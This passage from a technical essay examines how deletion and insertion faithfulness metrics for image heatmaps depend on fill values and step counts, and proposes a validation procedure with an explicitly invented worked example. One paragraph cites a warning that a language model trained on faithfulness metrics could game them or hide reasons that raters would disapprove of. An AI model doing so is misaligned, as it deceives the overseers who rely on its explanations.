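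Any difference between the two methods must come from their mask settings or from sampling noise. With $p$ = 0.1, a gap of 0.18 between two pixels' RISE values becomes a gap of 0.02 in SHAPE, so noise is a bigger problem for SHAPE, and some of the blotches may be noise. A useful control would score random blotches of the same size. If those also scored well, the metric would clearly be at fault. Without that control, the experiment shows that deletion and insertion scores don't measure how readable a heatmap is, but not that they fail to measure faithfulness.

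### Training an explanation on the metric

Møller and colleagues trained an explanation method, Ra-NEM, to get the best possible score. The network being explained stays fixed while a second network learns to produce heatmaps for it.

1. The second network produces a heatmap for a photograph.
2. The algorithm draws a random number $k$, adds random noise to the attributions and keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest values.
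3. It fills the other pixels with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the photograph, chosen at random.
4. It adjusts the second network to raise the probability that the fixed network gives to the original class.

Because every value of $k$ is equally likely, the average probability over many steps estimates the area under the insertion curve. The cut at $k$ pixels is too abrupt for ordinary training, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation to calculate the adjustments.

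Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, tested on 1,000 others, and scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It ranked first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532.

Training on a metric is a legitimate way to get good explanations if the metric is valid. Ra-NEM did well even with replacement values it hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't just learned to exploit one kind. On ConvNeXt, a version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on a test that used zeros and blur, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained on all three.

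But nearly all the evidence for Ra-NEM comes from removing pixels. With Ra-NEM's heatmaps, replacing only 17% of a photograph changed ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24% for RISE, although that test also fills pixels with zeros. Ra-NEM's heatmaps change, as they should, when Møller and colleagues scramble the fixed network's weights. They call this unsurprising, because the second network receives only the fixed network's internal values. They don't report a known-answer test.

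The training also rewards heatmaps that highlight enough pixels for the network to recognise the object. In one example, Ra-NEM highlights the handle of a hammer and the outline of its head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the network doesn't need most of the head. That may be right, but the pixels that are enough for recognition aren't necessarily the ones the network relies on in the intact photograph. A heatmap can get an excellent insertion score without showing which pixels the network relies on.

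### Mixing two replacement values

The published score also depends on pairing blur with insertion and zeros with deletion, which Møller and colleagues chose partly to make the result less sensitive to either fill. They also publish ConvNeXt scores that use the same fill for both curves, and from these we can calculate the score for the opposite pairing. The two mixed-fill scores must add up to the same total as the two single-fill scores, because both totals contain the same four areas.

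| ConvNeXt | Zeros for both | Blur for both | Blur for insertion, zeros for deletion (published) | Zeros for insertion, blur for deletion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.212 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 | 0.019 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 | 0.259 |

The last column assumes that all the published scores came from the same photographs and blur. RISE beats Integrated Gradients when both curves use zeros and when both use blur. Integrated Gradients wins by 0.079 with the published mix of zeros for one curve and blur for the other, but RISE would win by 0.193 if the two were swapped.

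The published mixture favors Integrated Gradients because changing the deletion fill from blur to zeros improves that method's score by 0.172 and RISE's by 0.055. Integrated Gradients tends to select scattered pixels, and setting those to zero probably disturbs a network much more than blurring them. Mixing two replacement values therefore adds a choice that can reverse a ranking.

Ra-NEM comes first in every column, so its lead doesn't depend on the pairing. But it is the only one of the three trained on these replacement values, so its score is evidence that the training worked but doesn't independently support the claim that its heatmaps are more faithful.

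Researchers could test each setting with the same technique, by training a heatmap network against it and checking whether the resulting heatmaps pass a known-answer test. A setting that gives its highest scores to heatmaps that fail the test is easy to exploit. Ra-NEM took 12 to 17 minutes to train for each network on one graphics card, so this check would often be practical.

The same concern applies to language models that explain themselves in words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) warns that a model trained on faithfulness metrics could learn tricks such as mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, or listing words without elaboration. A model could also learn to explain itself faithfully except where human raters would disapprove of its real reasons. The paper doesn't claim to have observed any of these behaviors.

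### Whether a right setting exists

When blur and noise give opposite rankings, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defend the second view for explanation methods. For example, changing the reference input from zero to the mean can reverse the sign that Integrated Gradients gives most features. They argue that this is correct behaviour, because the prediction is being compared with something different in each case. It becomes a fault only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present their result as the only possible one.

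The same argument applies to metrics, because a replacement value is also a point of comparison. In the two-feature model, no test could show that replacing $b$ with 0 is more correct than replacing it with 2. But Sarpong and Commey also write that a zero reference is almost always wrong for images. The two claims are consistent only if most people who explain images have a similar question in mind, and a black image is a poor point of comparison for that question.

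Some settings determine what a metric measures, while others only affect how accurately it does so. Group size in the deletion curve mostly affects accuracy. If the fill is fixed, the image with 56 pixels removed is the same whether the researcher removed them in groups of 14 or 28. The coarser curve consists of a subset of the finer curve's points, so smaller groups are always at least as informative, and the right choice is the smallest size the researcher has the compute to run.

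If the output stays between 0 and 1 and only falls, the average output along the curve, estimated with $K$ equal steps, is off by at most $1/(2K)$, which is about 0.018 for 28 steps. When the curve also rises in places, the researcher can sample points at random. Møller and colleagues use a bound under which 185 random points are enough to get within 0.1 of the true area with 95% probability, whatever the shape of the curve.

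For Faithfulness Correlation, using more random sets makes the estimate of the score more accurate, but changing their size changes what the score measures. Removing 28 pixels is a different intervention from removing a fifth of the photograph, and an explanation could predict the effect of one better than the other.

Depending on the question, the replacement value either defines what is measured or is one of several ways to measure it. Suppose a wildlife camera has a fault that turns some pixels black, and its owner wants to know which of those pixels matter most to the network. Black is then the right replacement, even if the resulting images look unusual. The owner might instead want to know what the network would do if ordinary background replaced part of a bird. Blurring, averaging neighbouring pixels and using a diffusion model are all ways to approximate that background, and some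 may do it better than others.

A metric can have a best setting for a stated question, but not in general. When two explanation methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their references, then measuring the error in each against a more compute-intensive calculation, and only then treating the disagreement as real. Researchers can run the same checks when two settings of a metric disagree.

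### A validation procedure

The following procedure combines published practice with inferences from the evidence so far.

1. Write down the question, the feasible set and the pass marks before scoring the explanation methods under comparison.
2. Choose settings using one group of images, networks and explanation methods, and confirm the choice on another.
3. Include a random explanation and a metric that always returns the same score as controls.
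4. Require each setting to pass both a reliability test and a known-answer test.
5. Report the rankings under every setting, including the rejected ones, with intervals.

Several parts of this procedure have precedents. Hedström and colleagues tested MetaQuantus with constant and random metrics, and Oikarinen and colleagues chose thresholds on 5% of their neurons and tested them on the rest. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend publishing results for each dataset as well as the average, and propose an open database of standardised benchmark results. The recommendations to fix everything in advance, keep the compared methods out of the tuning and publish the rejected settings are inferences from how rankings have changed.

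Wickstrøm and colleagues also say that the feasible set should depend on how the particular model responds. Researchers can still fix the set in advance by removing random parts of some images, as Blücher and colleagues do, and checking which fills the network can handle. This test requires no explanations, so it reveals nothing about which explanation method will score best.

### A worked case with six settings

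All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher is choosing among Integrated Gradients, LRP and GradCAM for a network that recognises bird species. The researcher wants to know which parts of a photograph would lower the score for the predicted species if they showed ordinary background instead. The feasible set has three fills (blur, the mean colour, and an average of neighbouring pixels with a little noise, as in ROAD) and two units of removal (single pixels and 16-by-16 patches). Each deletion curve has 28 steps.

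For the reliability test, the researcher ranks three other explanation methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad and occlusion) on each of 200 photographs. The stability score is the share of photographs on which the same method ranks first after a tiny change to the image and a new random draw.

For the known-answer test, the researcher trains a copy of the network on photographs in which a small coloured symbol determines the label, then confirms that swapping the symbol changes the prediction. In each of 200 pairs, the better explanation marks the whole symbol, and the worse one marks half of it and an equal area of background. The marked regions are the same size, which makes the test harder than telling an explanation from random scores. A tie counts as half a correct ranking. A setting must score at least 0.80 on both tests to pass.

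| Setting | Stability | Known-answer score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, pixels | 0.88 | 0.71 | Fail |
| Blur, patches | 0.93 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Mean colour, pixels | 0.90 | 0.58 | Fail |
| Mean colour, patches | 0.92 | 0.79 | Fail |
| Neighbour average, pixels | 0.74 | 0.83 | Fail |
| Neighbour average, patches | 0.91 | 0.89 | Pass |
| Constant metric (control) | 1.00 | 0.50 | Fail |

The constant metric ranks first on stability but fails the known-answer test. Mean colour with patches fails by 0.01, which is within the margin of error of about 0.06 for 200 pairs, so its ranking deserves almost as much attention as those of the settings that passed.

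Neighbour average leads blur, the other setting that passed, by 0.03. The two disagree on 26 pairs, with neighbour average right on 16 and blur on 10. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in three, so the researcher keeps both settings. They then repeat the known-answer test with a second network architecture and 200 new photographs. Neighbour average scores 0.84 and blur 0.85, so both pass again and neighbour average no longer leads.

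The researcher now scores the three methods being compared for the first time, using 200 more photographs and the original bird network. The table shows the average output along the deletion curve, where lower is better. The random control is a heatmap of random blotches. To get the intervals, the researcher repeatedly draws 200 photographs from the set with replacement and recalculates the lead.

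| Setting | Integrated Gradients | LRP | GradCAM | Random control | Winner's lead among the three methods (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour average, patches (passed) | 0.41 | **0.36** | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |
| Blur, patches (passed) | 0.47 | **0.44** | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
| Mean colour, patches | 0.33 | **0.31** | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05) |
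| Neighbour average, pixels | 0.44 | **0.42** | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
| Blur, pixels | **0.52** | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |
| Mean colour, pixels | **0.12** | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) |

LRP ranks first under both settings that passed, but its lead is clear only with neighbour average. That lead is 0.05, which also exceeds the error that using 28 steps could cause (at most 0.036 if both curves fall steadily). The researcher can reasonably choose LRP for this network and this question.

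The rejected settings show how far the result extends. Integrated Gradients wins under two of the three settings that remove single pixels, so the researcher shouldn't claim that LRP is more faithful in general. When the mean colour replaces single pixels, the random control beats both LRP and GradCAM. That score probably measures how much scattered grey pixels disturb the network. A reader who saw only this row, with its narrow interval, would draw the wrong conclusion.

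The intervals reflect only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of photographs. They don't include uncertainty about which setting is right, so the table needs all six rows.

### The reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, in three groups, for studies that use attributions. They do not present it as a standard that researchers have agreed on.

- The question: the model and the output it explains, the features and how the researcher displays them, and the reference input.
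- The method: how it represents a missing feature, its path or sampling plan, the formal properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds.
- The evidence: a check that the heatmap changes when the model's weights or training data do, at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and the known failures that could apply.

The checklist covers the explanation method's settings thoroughly but omits the metric's. One of its examples reports an insertion area of 0.74 for an image classifier without giving the fill or the number of steps, so nobody could reproduce or interpret it. The same example does give the amount of noise for its stability score.

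A simple remedy is to ask the same questions about the metric. For one of the passing settings in the worked case, the answers would be as follows.

| Item for the explanation | Matching question for the metric | Answer in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Which output does the curve record? | Probability of the predicted species |
| Features | What does each removal replace? | 16-by-16 patches |
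| Reference | What replaces them? | Average of neighbouring pixels, plus noise |
| Sampling plan | In what order, and in how many steps? | Highest attribution first, 28 steps |
| Randomness | Which seeds, and how much do repeated runs differ? | Seeds listed; first place unchanged on 91% of photographs |
| Evidence | Which tests did this setting pass? | Known-answer scores of 0.89 and 0.84 |

A deletion curve's description needs to state whether the curve records raw scores or class probabilities, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Removing a branch from an image might leave the network's raw score for "robin" unchanged but raise its score for "sparrow", which would lower the probability of "robin". The curve would then show that the branch matters only if it recorded probabilities.

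### Where the procedure can fail

The most serious mistake is to choose the setting using the methods being compared. Suppose researchers build known-answer pairs, each containing an Integrated Gradients heatmap and a randomly shuffled copy. Removing single pixels might rank the real heatmap above its copy in 95% of pairs, and removing patches might do so in 70%. With GradCAM's smoother heatmaps, the figures might be reversed. The researchers would then choose single pixels if they tuned on Integrated Gradients and patches if they tuned on GradCAM, and either choice would favour the method they tuned on. Confirming the result on new photographs wouldn't reveal this bias, because it would appear there too.

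Tuning without the compared methods reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the worked case, the setting was chosen partly using the gradient, which is closely related to Integrated Gradients, so the tuning could favour settings that suit both. Occlusion raises a similar problem if it uses the same fill as the metric. Holding out whole families of methods would be stricter. A method like Ra-NEM, which is trained on the metric itself, needs a test that doesn't remove pixels, because no choice of tuning methods can make a comparison on that metric fair.

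Deciding in advance is also hard because a researcher who has read the literature knows that changing from noise to blur can help LRP, and may let that influence the choice of feasible set without meaning to. It would be safer to have someone with no stake in the result choose the settings, or to have supporters of each method propose some. A researcher who later finds a fault in a setting can still drop it, as long as they publish the ranking it produced and the reason for dropping it.

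A setting that passes the known-answer test may still not work on the real network. In the worked case, the symbol is small and compact, but the bird network may rely on texture spread over the whole body. The researcher could add a second constructed case with scattered evidence, though some settings will probably pass only one of the two tests.

Sometimes no setting will pass. Lowering the pass mark until one does would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance. The researcher can report that the metric doesn't separate these explanation methods for this question, and choose between them on other grounds, such as the computation they require or a test with users.
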